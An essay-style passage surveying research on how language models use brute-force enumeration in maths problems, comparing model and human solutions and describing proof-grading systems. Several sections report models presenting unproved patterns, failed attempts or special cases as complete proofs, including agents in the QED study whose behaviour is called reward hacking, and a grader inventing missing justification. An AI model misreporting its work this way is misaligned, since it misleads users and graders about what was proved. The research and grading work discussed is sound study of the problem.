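The best-known mathematical precedent for proof by computer is the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that regions sharing a border differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken announced a proof in 1976. They first showed that a smallest map needing five colours would have to contain at least one of a finite list of well over a thousand configurations. A computer then checked each configuration and showed that no such smallest map can contain it, because a smaller map would then need five colours too. Therefore no map needs five colours. The first part of the proof gives a reason why the list covers every case, which a bounded search lacks.

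The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected in 1979 that nobody can survey this proof, meaning read it through and check every step. Mathematicians accept the computer's part on evidence that the machine and the program are reliable, which is more like the evidence for an experimental result. He concluded that accepting the theorem means changing the concept of proof.

Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker replied in 1980 that ordinary proofs contain the same element, since anyone who relies on a calculation trusts that whoever did it made no mistake. Paul Teller argued the same year that surveying a proof is how people find out whether it is correct, not part of what makes it a proof. The practical worry has also shrunk since 2005, when Georges Gonthier had the whole proof checked in Coq, a proof assistant like Lean.

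Dean and Naibo (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty*, describe brute force as a "generate-and-test" procedure that lists candidates and applies a definite test to each. It typically makes little use of what the problem is about and takes far more steps than a person could follow.

One of Dean and Naibo's examples concerns Pythagorean triples, such as 3, 4 and 5, where 3² + 4² = 5². The question is whether the whole numbers from 1 to n can each be coloured red or blue so that no triple is all one colour. In 2016 Marijn Heule and two colleagues used a computer to show that this is possible for n = 7,824 but not for n = 7,825. The proof is about 200 terabytes, too long for anyone to read, but Dean and Naibo accept it as correct because the researchers formally verified it.

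Complaints about enumeration can therefore mean two things. The first is that a search is unsound because it leaves cases unchecked, so its conclusion may be false. GPT-5's formula from the grids up to 8×8 had this fault. The second is that a sound search explains little. The 200-terabyte proof leaves no doubt about 7,825, but it doesn't explain why the colouring fails at that number rather than another. An olympiad marker would deduct points only for the first fault.

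The polygon problem is a small example of what an explanation adds. The program counted 940 pairs, which are those in which one of m and n is at most 5 and the other is at least 7 (2 · 5 · 94 = 940). A side as long as the radius spans a sixth of the circle. As a shrinks towards 0, b approaches the radius, so the sides of length b cover about n/6 of the circle. Likewise, as b shrinks towards 0, the sides of length a cover about m/6. If one of these fractions is below 1 and the other is above 1, some lengths in between must cover the circle exactly. This explains why six is the dividing line, and it gives the count for any other limit on m and n.

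Brute force can also find proofs that people can read. In 1996 William McCune's theorem prover EQP solved the Robbins problem, a question about the axioms of Boolean algebra that had been open since the 1930s. Dean and Naibo count its method as brute force. The successful run took eight days and generated 49,548 equations, but the derivation it found has only 13 lines. Buzzard recounts that within a year Bernd Dahn had simplified the proof and written it up as a seven-page paper.

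### When a problem asks only for the answer

The main objection to the favourable view is that exploration is harmless only if a proof follows. A model that runs a script, finds a pattern and stops has explored the problem without proving the result. McCune's search ended in a derivation, and Legendre's formula remained a conjecture until somebody proved it. The polynomial example shows that even an attempted proof may not be enough.

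Defenders can reply that final-answer problems, such as those in the AIME and some of those in PYMATH, don't require a proof. The automated system that solved the tiling problem marked 36% to 43% of the claims in its reports as verified by code on two years of the AIME, compared with 14% to 17% on three proof contests.

This is a good reply to the charge that the model failed to do its task, but it is less convincing on whether the answer can be trusted. The tiling problem asks for a number, and even someone who wanted only that number would have been misled by a formula that fits every grid from 2×2 to 8×8 but gives the wrong answer, 3,037, for the full grid.

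## The view that enumeration stands in for missing insight, tested against human solutions

On the tiling problem, GPT-5 found the right formula by searching small grids but could not prove it, and a person seems to have supplied the idea behind Gemini 3 Pro's proof. This fits the least favourable explanation, that a model enumerates because it cannot find the idea needed for a short proof. Gangloff (2026), in *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity*, suggests that current models are good mainly at recombining and searching over existing building blocks, but leaves open whether this is right. *Mathematics for and by human cognition* (2026) adds that models lack the limits that make people stop and rethink. A person bored by a long calculation may look for a better way to represent the problem, while a model can keep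 widening its search.

If models enumerate as a substitute for missing insight, they should do so most on problems whose key idea they cannot find, and less when someone gives them a hint. Telling them not to enumerate should have little effect or lead to fewer correct answers, because the instruction doesn't give them the missing idea.

### Brute force on brainteasers

*Creativity or Brute Force?* (Han, Xia and colleagues, 2025) compares the solutions of seven models with human ones. It uses the puzzles that users of the website Braingle rated hardest, excluding unclear ones, for a total of 242 mathematical and 236 logic puzzles. It defines brute force as a "simple, exhaustive search strategy" that tries possibilities until one works. Typical signs are code, guess-and-check, and calculations too long for a person. A creative solution instead uses an insight to make the problem smaller. OpenAI's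 o3, one of the seven models, judged whether each solution was correct and whether it used brute force.

In one puzzle, Sandy and Sue each have a whole number of dollars, at most a million. If Sue gave Sandy a certain sum, they would have equal amounts, and if Sandy gave Sue the same sum, Sue would have twice as much as Sandy. Moving the first digit of Sue's amount to the end gives Sandy's amount. With a plain prompt, o3 derived that Sue has 7k dollars and Sandy 5k for some whole number k. It then wrote that a "direct check" gives only one solution, with 538,461 dollars for Sue and 384,615 for Sandy. Since 7k is at most a million, k can take only 142,857 values, and checking them all would be a proof. However, o3 did not show a complete check.

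The researchers also used a prompt that gave no credit for brute force or for unjustified steps. This time o3 wrote Sue's amount as a first digit d followed by a number R. If the amount has n digits, the ratio of 5 to 7 gives

65R = d(5·10ⁿ⁻¹ − 7).

From this o3 went straight to n = 6, d = 5 and R = 38,461, the same answer, but skipped a short justification. The bracket is never divisible by 5, so d must be 5, and for n up to 6 the bracket is divisible by 13 only when n = 6. On this puzzle, o3 could find the idea when it had a reason to look for it.

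The table gives percentages for all the mathematical puzzles. The first three models are smaller ones that DeepSeek trained on the output of its R1 model.

| Model | Accuracy, plain prompt | Brute force, plain prompt | Brute force, told not to | Brute force, with a hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 17.2 | 36.4 | 35.6 | 38.4 |
| Qwen 14B | 41.2 | 37.6 | 34.0 | 38.0 |
| Llama 70B | 42.4 | 33.6 | 32.8 | 28.4 |
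| DeepSeek-V3 | 58.0 | 40.8 | 38.4 | 38.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.0 | 24.1 | 20.0 | 20.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66.8 | 20.0 | 17.6 | 21.2 |
| o3 | 79.6 | 13.0 | 6.3 | 9.9 |

The three most accurate models used brute force least, as the view predicts. The other four show no such trend, and DeepSeek-V3, the most accurate of them, used brute force most.

The human solutions used brute force on about 13% of the puzzles, the same rate as o3 with the plain prompt, but mostly on different puzzles. o3 did not use it on about two thirds of the puzzles where the human solution did. For the 30 hardest mathematical puzzles, o3 was also used to count the steps that needed an insight, and it found about two per solution in both the human solutions and its own. DeepSeek-R1 counted 3.9 per human solution and 3.3 per o3 solution. These figures don't suggest that o3's solutions contained far fewer insights than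 the human ones, though some of the counts are o3's assessment of its own work.

Telling o3 not to use brute force halved how often it did so and left its accuracy at 79.6%. This is evidence against the view that enumeration stands in for missing insight, because a model that searched for lack of a better idea should have got fewer answers right. But the judge read only the written solution, so o3 may sometimes have searched in its hidden reasoning and then written up a derivation. The rates also leave out some of the hardest puzzles, on which o3 returned no response. For the other models, the instruction lowered the rate by only 0.8 to 4.1 points, which fits the view better.

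The hints test the view more directly, since a good hint supplies part of the missing idea. On the mathematical puzzles, four models used less brute force with hints and three used slightly more. On the logic puzzles, hints lowered the rate for six of the seven models, and o3's rate fell from 17.9% to 9.4%. The instruction alone lowered o3's rate only to 12.9% and did not help the four weakest models. So a missing idea may well explain some of the brute force on logic puzzles.

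Han and colleagues also checked whether each model could summarise the human solution accurately. They argue that the same barrier leads a model to use brute force and stops it from understanding the human solution. Their figures only partly support this. On the mathematical puzzles with the plain prompt, the link is clear for just two models, and o3 used brute force slightly less often on puzzles whose solutions it failed to summarise. When told not to use brute force, all seven models used it more often on puzzles whose solutions they failed to summarise than on the rest. For DeepSeek-R1 the rates were 29.4% and 15.9%. Perhaps the instruction prevented brute force only where a model had another method. But the logic puzzles show no consistent pattern, and for o3 the comparison depends on a handful of solutions.

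The use of brute force varied widely with the type of puzzle. With the plain prompt, o3 used it on 26.3% of arithmetic puzzles but only 3.5% of algebra and 4.3% of geometry puzzles. DeepSeek-V3 used it on 85% of arithmetic puzzles. Han and colleagues suggest that models treat arithmetic puzzles as searches that take little computation, such as trying all possible digits. Difficulty seems to have mattered much less. On a four-point scale, the average rating was 2.81 for the mathematical puzzles on which o3 used brute force and 2.80 for the others, although all the puzzles come from the hard end of the scale. If a model searches when searching takes little computation, rather than when the puzzle is hard, enumeration looks more like a reasonable choice than a substitute for missing insight.

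The study's label also covers searches that are valid proofs. In one logic puzzle, three students each take three of four subjects, and exactly two of each student's statements are true. Each student has four possible sets of subjects, so testing all 64 combinations gives a proof by exhaustion. *ComBench* separates two faults that can occur in such a solution. "Missing Core Mechanism" means the proof lacks the central idea, and "Incomplete Case Analysis" means it omits necessary cases. Grading the searches for both faults would show how often an incomplete search also lacks the central idea, which the rates of brute force alone cannot show.

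### What mathematicians saw in o3-mini's reasoning

Written solutions don't show how a model reached its answer. Epoch AI asked fourteen mathematicians to read the full reasoning of o3-mini, an OpenAI model from early 2025, on 29 FrontierMath problems. OpenAI supplied the text, which users don't normally see. The model had answered 13 of the problems correctly.

One mathematician called o3-mini a "vibes-based inductive reasoner" with a mathematician's curiosity, which looked for simple experiments to help it understand a problem. This habit would be a strength in a person who then looked for a proof. But another reader complained that o3-mini, unlike a human mathematician, did not then try to prove what it had discovered. On one problem it guessed a correct statement, used it without proof, and got the right answer. Epoch AI found that a substantial minority of the correct answers skipped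 some of the intended reasoning in this way.

The mathematicians thought the model's greatest limitation was perhaps its lack of creativity and depth. They rated its use of relevant theorems at least 3 out of 5 on about two thirds of the problems, which suggests that knowledge was not the problem. One of them said that the model made no real progress once it had tried its few favourite ideas, whereas a professional combinatorialist would have looked for other ways to frame the problem.

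These comments support the view for an early 2025 model, but they describe two different failings, not trying to prove a conjecture and running out of ideas. A model that doesn't try to prove its conjecture may still be able to, and if its training rewarded only answers, that training did little to encourage proofs. The view is about the second failing, but the mathematicians do not report that the model turned to enumeration when it ran out of ideas. The problems are also closer to research than to an olympiad, and many depend on specialised theory.

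### How people use small cases

People try small cases too. In *How to Solve It* (1945), George Pólya advises readers who are stuck to look at a more special problem. One of Pólya's examples starts from the observation that 1³ + 2³ + 3³ + 4³ is 100, a perfect square. The sums for one, two and three cubes are 1, 9 and 36, so all four are squares, of 1, 3, 6 and 10. These are the sums 1, 1 + 2, 1 + 2 + 3 and so on, which suggests that the first n cubes always add up to (n(n+1)/2)². The cases have now done their work, and the proof is a line of algebra. Going from n − 1 to n increases the formula by

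(n(n+1)/2)² − (n(n−1)/2)² = n³,

which is exactly the next cube.

People also check cases at the end of an argument, after an idea has shortened the list. One of the Braingle puzzles is to arrange the digits 1, 1, 3, 3, 7, 7, 9 and 9 so that the number is prime, its reverse is prime, and every pair of neighbouring digits forms a prime in both directions. There are 2,520 arrangements. The human solution starts from the fact that a 9 can stand only next to a 7, because 91, 39 and 99 aren't prime. The number must therefore have the form 97????79, 9797???? or ????7979. The two 3s cannot be neighbours, so the four missing digits must be 1313, 3131 or 3113, which leaves nine numbers to test. Only 97,131,379 and its reverse pass.

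This human solution also has a gap, because its list of candidates omits 97,973,113 and its reverse. The answer is still right, because the reverse, 31,137,979, is 19 × 1,638,841. When Han and colleagues asked o3 to break the solution into steps, o3's list included the missing pair.

In Problem 1 of the 2025 IMO, one idea reduces infinitely many cases to a finite check. The points (a, b) with positive integer coordinates and a + b ≤ n + 1 form a triangle with n points along each side. A line is "sunny" if it isn't parallel to any side of the triangle. The task is to find, for each n from 3 upwards, how many lines can be sunny when n different lines cover all the points.

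According to Epoch AI, the key observation for a human solver is that when n is at least 4, one of the lines must run along a side of the triangle. The triangle has 3n − 3 points on its edge, and a line that doesn't run along a side passes through at most two of them. So n such lines cover at most 2n edge points, which is less than 3n − 3 when n is at least 4. Removing the line along the side leaves n − 1 lines that cover a triangle with n − 1 points on each side, and the number of sunny lines stays the same. A solver can repeat this until n = 3. Evan Chen, who coaches the US team, states the reduction in a single sentence.

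Only six points and three lines then remain to check:

- No sunny lines: take the vertical lines x = 1, x = 2 and x = 3.
- One: replace x = 3 with a sunny line through (3, 1).
- Three: join (1, 1) to (2, 2), (1, 2) to (3, 1), and (1, 3) to (2, 1).
- Two is impossible. The third line would be parallel to a side. If it isn't the side itself, the two sunny lines must cover the three points on that side, and each can cover only one. If it is the side, three points remain, and any two of them lie on a line parallel to a side, so each sunny line again covers only one.

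Adding lines along a side extends the three constructions to every larger n, so the answer is 0, 1 or 3. A script that tested n = 3 to 8 would find the same three numbers each time, but without the reduction it would prove nothing about n = 9.

No publicly available model solved this problem when MathArena tested them. Experimental models from Google and OpenAI solved it in July 2025 by proving the same reduction as Chen, but they used paragraphs of algebra where Chen used a sentence. Epoch AI suggests that these two models could not picture how removing a side leaves a smaller triangle, so they needed algebra to prove it. This weakness differs from the one the view describes, because both models found the idea and proved it for every n, and lacked only the short way of seeing it.

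### Search costs on harder problems

If models make up for missing ideas by searching, they should fall behind people as problems get harder. The mathematician Timothy Gowers made a prediction of this kind at a workshop in September 2025. Holmes and Schmitt (2026), in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, explain it with a toy model. Suppose a proof is a string of N symbols from an alphabet of A symbols, so that a blind search has Aᴺ candidates. Good judgement rules out most of them in advance, which has the effect of shortening the string. If people have to search through Aᵖᴺ candidates and machines through A^(qN), then

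machine time = a × (human time)ᵇ, where b = q/p

and a reflects the machine's greater speed at each step. If people are better at ruling out candidates, b is greater than 1, and the machine eventually loses its advantage.

Holmes and Schmitt estimated b from 3,840 attempts by models at 50 Project Euler problems. They measured human time from the five fastest solvers of each problem, and machine effort by the number of tokens a model generated per correct answer. The estimate of b was below 1 for 20 of 25 model set-ups. For GPT-5.4 it was 0.644, so when a problem takes people twice as long, the model uses only about 1.6 times as many tokens. On this measure the models scaled better than the people, the opposite of the prediction.

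However, the measure detects enumeration poorly. It counts the tokens a model writes but not the work its programs do, so a long search by script registers as little effort. Holmes and Schmitt note that models can try out strategies in code where a person would derive the right one. They also leave out problems that a model solved in fewer than half its attempts, where a lack of ideas would be easiest to see. Their result shows that searching remains practical on harder problems of this kind, but not that the models needed less of it.

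### Computation in correct proofs

*Not All Proofs Are Equal* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2026) evaluated newer models, up to August 2026, and counted only solutions with a correct answer and a complete justification. Its benchmark, ProofRank, has 382 problems with short final answers, most of them from proof contests. One of its measures, "computational ease", is how well a proof avoids brute-force algebra, enumeration, case checking and other heavy calculation. An LLM judge compares two models' proofs of the same problem and picks the one that better avoids such calculation. The judge agreed with the researchers' own choices 82.1% of the time.

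Each model's rating is calculated from the comparisons. A model rated d points above another should have the lighter proof in a fraction 1/(1 + e^(−d/400)) of their comparisons. The last two columns of the table give the results when the models were asked to use less computation.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Computational ease | Change in ease when asked | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
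| GPT-5.6-Sol | 93.4 | 1609 | +444 | −2.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.3 | 1566 | +319 | +0.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 72.0 | 1636 | +239 | −10.9 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 71.2 | 852 | +426 | −7.1 |
| GLM-5 | 49.1 | 829 | +411 | +1.2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 29.3 | 1414 | +103 | +2.9 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro has the highest rating for ease and GLM-5 the lowest. The 807-point gap implies that DeepSeek-V4-Pro's proof would be lighter in about 88% of comparisons. The three most accurate models also have the highest ease ratings, which fits the idea that stronger models need less calculation because they find better arguments. But Gemini-3.7-Flash is almost as accurate as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and its proofs are among the heaviest. Qwen3.5-397B has the lowest accuracy of the 13 main models but writes fairly light proofs when it succeeds, which Petrov and colleagues attribute to a preference for elegant ideas. A model's style is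 therefore a poor guide to how many problems it can solve.

Across the 11 models that Petrov and colleagues tested with the new prompt, the median changes were a gain of 250 rating points and a loss of 2.3 points of accuracy. A 250-point gain means a model's new proof would be lighter than its usual one in about 65% of comparisons. GPT-5.4's proofs became clearly lighter with no loss of accuracy. It could evidently produce lighter arguments for many problems but didn't do so by default, so a lack of insight cannot explain all its calculation. DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 10.9 points of accuracy, which suggests that calculation was the only method that worked for it on some problems. Some of the lost accuracy may instead come from lighter proofs that left out a step.

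Petrov and colleagues also grouped solutions by method and compared them with published human solutions. On average, 24% of a model's correct solutions matched no human method in the collection, and 31% of the human solutions matched no model's method. In geometry, 47.3% of GPT-5.4's correct solutions had no human match. Models often replaced a geometric argument with coordinates, complex numbers or trigonometry. In number theory, the unmatched solutions often relied on obscure results from the literature, which is nearly the opposite of brute force. So much of the difference from human solutions is unrelated to enumeration.

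### Different does not have to mean worse

Petrov and colleagues warn that their collection of human solutions is incomplete, so a method that matches none of them isn't necessarily new or unnatural. Published solutions also contain only the idea that worked, though a contestant may have filled pages with small cases and failed attempts first. Han and colleagues suggest that this is one reason some models' solutions are longer than human ones. Their 13% is how often people published a brute-force solution, and people probably used brute force more often while solving the puzzles. A fair test would compare models' reasoning with the rough work of human solvers, recorded as they worked on the same problems.

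Heavy calculation can also be perfectly good deduction. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4’s math capabilities*, which xAI commissioned to assess its mid-2025 model, gives an example from the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination. Rotate the parabola y = x² − 4 by 60° anticlockwise about the origin, and find where it meets the original in the lower right quarter of the plane. Grok 4 and other models wrote down the equation of the rotated curve, substituted y = x² − 4, and solved

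3x⁴ + 2√3x³ − 25x² − 6√3x + 40 = 0.

A human solver can notice that the parabola is symmetric, so rotating it has the same effect as reflecting it in the line y = −√3x. The point must lie on that line, which gives x² + √3x − 4 = 0. This quadratic is a factor of the models' equation, so both routes give the same root, and both are proofs. Epoch AI comments, "Grinds are good, if you can get them." Petrov and colleagues likewise note that computation-heavy proofs are typically more rigorous and less likely to omit a small step.

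When a problem is finite, enumeration can stand in for a missing insight and be equally sound. Another problem from the same exam asks for the number of triples of positive integers a, b and c, each at most 3⁶, for which a³ + b³ + c³ is a multiple of 3⁷. Without code, Grok 4 got the right answer in only 2 of 100 attempts. A short script can test all 387,420,489 triples, which would prove the count without any insight into remainders.

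Some problems require an insight that no calculation can replace. In a problem from the 2024 IMO, a snail called Turbo tries to cross a board of 2,024 rows and 2,023 columns. Every row except the first and last hides one monster, and no column has more than one. Each time Turbo meets a monster, he has to start again from the top, but he remembers where it was. The task is to find the fewest attempts that guarantee he gets across.

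The answer is 3. Turbo uses the first attempt to find the monster in the second row. If it isn't at the edge of the board, he can go round it on either side, stepping down to the third row and then across to the cell beneath the monster. The third row has only one monster, so at least one side is safe, and the rest of the column below the first monster must be empty. A monster at the edge needs a different path. Grok 4 gave the answer 3 in several of its ten runs, but with a strategy that doesn't work. The strategy used two of Turbo's attempts to find the monsters in two neighbouring columns and then zigzagged between them, which fails if the monsters are diagonal neighbours. In those runs, Grok 4 filled in for the missing idea with a false argument and didn't use enumeration.

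## How unproved enumeration is presented as conclusive

Grok 4's strategy for Turbo rests on a false claim, which a careful reader can find and refute. An incomplete search is harder to spot because every line of the write-up may be true. It can mislead readers if the write-up gives the answer but omits how far the search went and what remains open.

### Phrases that mark the switch

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues read 70 suspicious solutions and found tool-induced myopia in 38. They also collected the phrases that came before or signalled it, merged near-identical ones with a text-matching program, and sorted the most common into four groups.

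| Kind of wording | Distinct phrasings | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical checking | 17 | "one checks numerically", "let's verify numerically" |
| Verification by code | 13 | "let's double-check with code", "use Python to analyze" |
| Apparent convergence | 12 | "results seem to be converging", "verify this pattern" |
| Systematic search | 4 | "use code to check possible values", "exhaustive check up to x" |

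Some of these phrases are much more informative than others. "Exhaustive check up to x" gives the range, so a reader knows that the cases beyond x are open. "One checks numerically" gives no range or precision and makes the check sound routine. The second group includes "symbolic computation to verify analytical results", which is good practice if the solution contains a derivation to verify. The researchers treat the phrases as hints of myopia, not proof, and did not count how often the same phrases occur in sound solutions.

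Solutions from less capable models often included phrases like these when they switched to enumeration, while GPT-5's solutions substituted code output for a derivation without any such phrase. Searching for the phrases would therefore catch the weaker models but miss the strongest one. GPT-5's reasoning may have mentioned the switch, but OpenAI hides most of that reasoning from users, so the omission is not necessarily concealment.

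Claude Opus 4 commented on its progress as it tried to find the largest possible number of overdetermined subsets of n points. After one run it wrote, "Good, the basic logic is working." Later it wrote that for n = 2, 3 and 4 "we're achieving the bound 2ⁿ⁻¹ − n", and set out to "verify this pattern more carefully".

The pattern consists of only three numbers, 0, 1 and 4, and the formula (n − 2)² fits them equally well, but it gives 9 for n = 5 where the correct formula gives 11. The search alone could not have singled out 2ⁿ⁻¹ − n, so the formula probably came from an argument the model hadn't written down or from memory of a published solution. The model had not shown that the formula is a bound either, because finding a set with four such subsets doesn't rule out a set with five. Further runs could have decided between 9 and 11, but they could not have proved the formula for every n. The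 printed transcript breaks off here, so it shows the model's next step but not the wording of its final answer.

### Proofs for the 2025 USA olympiad

The models in that study may have seen a prompt that asked only for an answer. But in *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) told the models to include every step of the proof and warned, "It does not suffice to merely state the result." They began the test in March 2025, within hours of the release of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad problems. Each model attempted each of the six problems four times. Four experts with national-team or team-selection experience marked the solutions, and two of them scored each problem out of seven points.

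The later version of the paper covers eleven models. Out of 42 points, DeepSeek-R1's May 2025 version averaged 12.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro 10.3, o3 9.1 and o4-mini 8.0. None of the other seven averaged more than 2.0. These scores are out of date, since by August 2026 GPT-5.6-Sol was writing complete proofs for 93% of the problems in ProofRank. But the markers' record of how the earlier models' proofs failed is still useful.

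The models presented every attempt as a solution except two at Problem 2, where o3 wrote that it could not produce a rigorous one. Human contestants, by contrast, usually know when they have failed. Later, stronger models also presented failed attempts at harder questions as solutions. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) recounts a test in which the best available systems, including GPT-5.2 Pro, failed on nearly all of ten research questions with unpublished answers. The systems produced long, well-formatted proofs that were wrong in substance, without stating that they did not know the answers.

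The markers of the olympiad solutions often found that a model had asserted a pattern from small cases as a general fact. Problem 2 is about a polynomial P of degree n with no repeated roots and a nonzero constant term. For some k smaller than n, every divisor of P of the form aₖxᵏ + … + a₀ has at least one coefficient equal to zero. The task is to prove that P has a root that isn't a real number. Google's Flash-Thinking model assumed that all the roots were real and took them to be 1, 2, …, n. It found a divisor with no zero coefficients and claimed a contradiction for every P. Its example works because all the chosen roots are positive. A proof must also cover roots of both signs, where a coefficient can vanish, as in (x − 1)(x + 1) = x² − 1.

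Problem 5 is to find every k for which the sum of the kth powers of the binomial coefficients in row n of Pascal's triangle is always a multiple of n + 1. For k = 4, DeepSeek-R1 tested n up to 6 without finding a failure. For n = 7 it reported a sum of 1,894,391, which is not a multiple of 8, and ruled out k = 4. One counterexample would have been enough, but the correct sum is 3,395,016, which is a multiple of 8. The error could have been caught because the reported sum is odd, while the eight coefficients in that row come in equal pairs, so their fourth powers must add up to an even number.

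QwQ, a model from Alibaba, correctly concluded that the answer to Problem 5 is all even k. It then boxed the number 2, writing that "the minimal solution is typically expected" and that the problem required a boxed answer, which it did not. Petrov and colleagues blame reinforcement learning, in which a program decides the reward by looking for the final answer in a box.

Nine of the 44 solutions to the geometry problem were correct, and all nine relied on long algebraic calculations without geometric insight. The researchers find this worrying because such calculations rarely work on harder problems. But the nine solutions are still proofs, as is the models' calculation for the rotated parabola.

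### Toy cases and rounded numbers

Three months later, *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (Sheng, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) tested separately for two of these habits: generalising from a few examples and relying on rounded numbers. Medal-level olympiad contestants wrote 200 new inequality problems for the study. In each problem, models must find the best possible constant in an inequality or the correct sign between two expressions, so a program can check the answer. The models were also prompted to give "clear, rigorous, and logically sound steps".

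One of their training problems shows why a few examples can be enough to get the answer. For positive a, b and c with abc = 1, the model has to choose the sign between

(b + c)/√a + (c + a)/√b + (a + b)/√c and √a + √b + √c + 3.

The options are ≤, ≥, =, <, > and "none of the above". If a, b and c are all 1, both expressions equal 6, which rules out < and >. If they are 4, 1 and 1/4, the first is 14.875 and the second 6.5, which rules out ≤ and =. A model that then picks ≥ is right, but it has not ruled out "none of the above", which would be correct if the first expression were smaller for some other values. A proof using the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means rules this out in a few lines.

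Four LLM judges checked the steps of each solution. The toy-case judge flagged general conclusions based only on particular values, such as a claim that an inequality always holds because it holds for a = 1, b = 2 and c = 3. The approximation judge flagged rounding that affected the derivation or the answer, such as replacing √2 with 1.414, but allowed rounded values in side remarks. The other two checked for logical gaps and arithmetic errors.

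On average, 59.7% of solutions failed the toy-case test and 26.9% failed the approximation test. Models gave the right answer to 43.0% of the problems, but only 5.0% of solutions had the right answer and passed all four tests. Grok 3 mini's score dropped the most, from 71.5% to 6.0%, when counting only solutions that also passed the tests. o3 scored highest on this stricter measure, at 21.0%, down from 37.0% for right answers alone, and it failed the toy-case test on only 6.5% of problems.

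Toy cases explain only part of the fall, because 85.0% of solutions failed the test for logical gaps, which would have kept accuracy to at most 15% even without the other three tests. The average failure rate for approximation is probably too low, since two Gemini models never failed that test but answered at most 7% of the problems correctly. They may have hit the 10,000-token limit before writing much that a judge could fault. The judges seem fairly reliable. On a sample of solutions, the toy-case judge agreed with human labels 91% of the time and the approximation judge 96%, whereas a single judge that assessed everything at once did poorly.

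### Why checking each step is not enough

Gemini-2.5-Flash's solution to the six-integers problem has correct equations, correct script output and a correct conclusion, so a grader who checks only whether each line is true will accept it. But the conclusion, introduced with "therefore", does not follow from the lines before it, and the grader has to check that inference to find the fault. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues warn that automatic step scorers can miss such shortcuts because they lack a view of the whole solution.

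Some solutions are incomplete even though they contain no incorrect step. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes one from Hard2Verify, a collection of 200 solutions by GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Experts had labelled each of the collection's 1,860 steps, and 42 solutions counted as valid because all their steps were labelled correct. Nie and colleagues re-examined these 42 and reclassified five as invalid. Four contained a false step that the experts had missed. The fifth omitted the entire upper-bound half of the proof, which takes a full page in the official solution. The experts had not caught this omission because they labelled only the steps that were present.

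Model graders also fill gaps in proofs themselves. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, describe a proof with an incomplete case analysis that the open model GPT-OSS-120B marked as correct. The model had invented the missing justification instead of reporting the gap. One of their remedies, a prompt called "Proof Repair", makes use of this habit by telling the model to fix the proof and then reject it if the fixes were more than trivial.

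Stricter step-by-step grading is not a good remedy, because a prompt that demanded it led models to reject many correct proofs, and GPT-5.2's accuracy fell by 27.3%. Naik and colleagues suggest that models checking a proof line by line may miss how its overall structure resolves an apparent problem in one place.

### Comparing the question with what the solution establishes

Nie and colleagues built a grading system, OSVerify, that looks at the whole and the parts separately. One model searches the full solution for possible errors, then splits it into smaller pieces and searches those. A second model judges each suspected error several times and decides whether it is real and serious enough to reject the solution. For the full solution only, the search includes a fault called "task incomplete". The instructions tell the model to report it when, for example:

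- the question asks for a maximum or minimum, but the solution gives only a construction or only a bound;
- the question asks for all solutions, but the solution proves only examples, one direction or part of the list;
- the problem needs a case analysis, and a case or a range of values is missing;
- the solution states an answer without the main argument for it.

The report must compare what the question requires with what the solution establishes. The six-integers problem requires every set of six consecutive integers that works, but the solution establishes only that three sets work and that no others do up to the script's limit. Nie and colleagues do not apply this test to excerpts, because half of a complete proof would always look incomplete.

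The table compares OSVerify with a simpler method in which a model judges the whole solution 16 times and the votes decide. It shows the percentage of invalid solutions each method rejected while rejecting no more than 5% of the valid ones, with GPT-OSS-120B as the grader. In the last column, the model that judges suspected errors has had special training.

| Source of the solutions | Voting | OSVerify | OSVerify with training |
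|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam, an undergraduate contest | 38.4 | 70.4 | 89.6 |
| Hard2Verify | 69.2 | 84.7 | 83.2 |
| First Proof, research questions | 35.9 | 58.0 | 62.3 |

Nie and colleagues do not report results by type of fault, so it is unclear how many of the extra rejections were for missing cases. They also set the rejection thresholds on the same solutions they used for the test. In a separate check with thresholds set on other Putnam solutions, untrained OSVerify still rejected 45 of 58 invalid solutions and only 2 of 50 valid ones.

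The grading prompt in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* distinguishes a "critical error", which breaks the argument, from a "justification gap", where the conclusion may be right but the argument is incomplete. An unproved search that finds the right answer is a justification gap. On the audit form in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026), the grader restates the exact claim and the cases it covers, lists the computations and heuristic assumptions, and separates the facts verified from those the solution merely claims.

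### Deception, error or convention

A model deceives its reader if it recognises the gap in its proof and hides it. *QED* (An, Ye and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to showing this. The researchers gave research problems to coding agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The agents sometimes proved only a special case and presented it as the original theorem, which the researchers call a form of reward hacking. The agents also tended to write "it is straightforward to verify" at the hardest step, while proving routine lemmas at length. The researchers don't report how often this happened. Like the lists of trains that GPT-5 presented as rules, such proofs look designed to pass a check, but training can lead a model to write them even if it never recognises the gap.

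The evidence for simple error is better. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that when a model was asked to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when a separate grader easily found flaws. An and colleagues first had the same model write and check proofs in separate calls. The checking call did not include the earlier reasoning, so there was no earlier position to defend, but it often missed subtle flaws too. Neither finding is specifically about searches without a cutoff, which may be easier to notice than other flaws.

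Convention explains other cases. QwQ put the number 2 in its box, but its response added that, strictly speaking, the correct answer was all even positive integers. It disclosed the full answer while following a format that it wrongly treated as required. Similarly, a student who finds a pattern and writes down the number isn't lying if the exam marks only answers. This explanation does not cover most of the unproved patterns in *Proof or Bluff?*, because the prompt required all the steps. Conventions also differ on how much a proof may leave out. Nie and colleagues told their graders to accept concise sketches for research questions but not for olympiad problems, though failing to attempt a required case is a serious fault in both.

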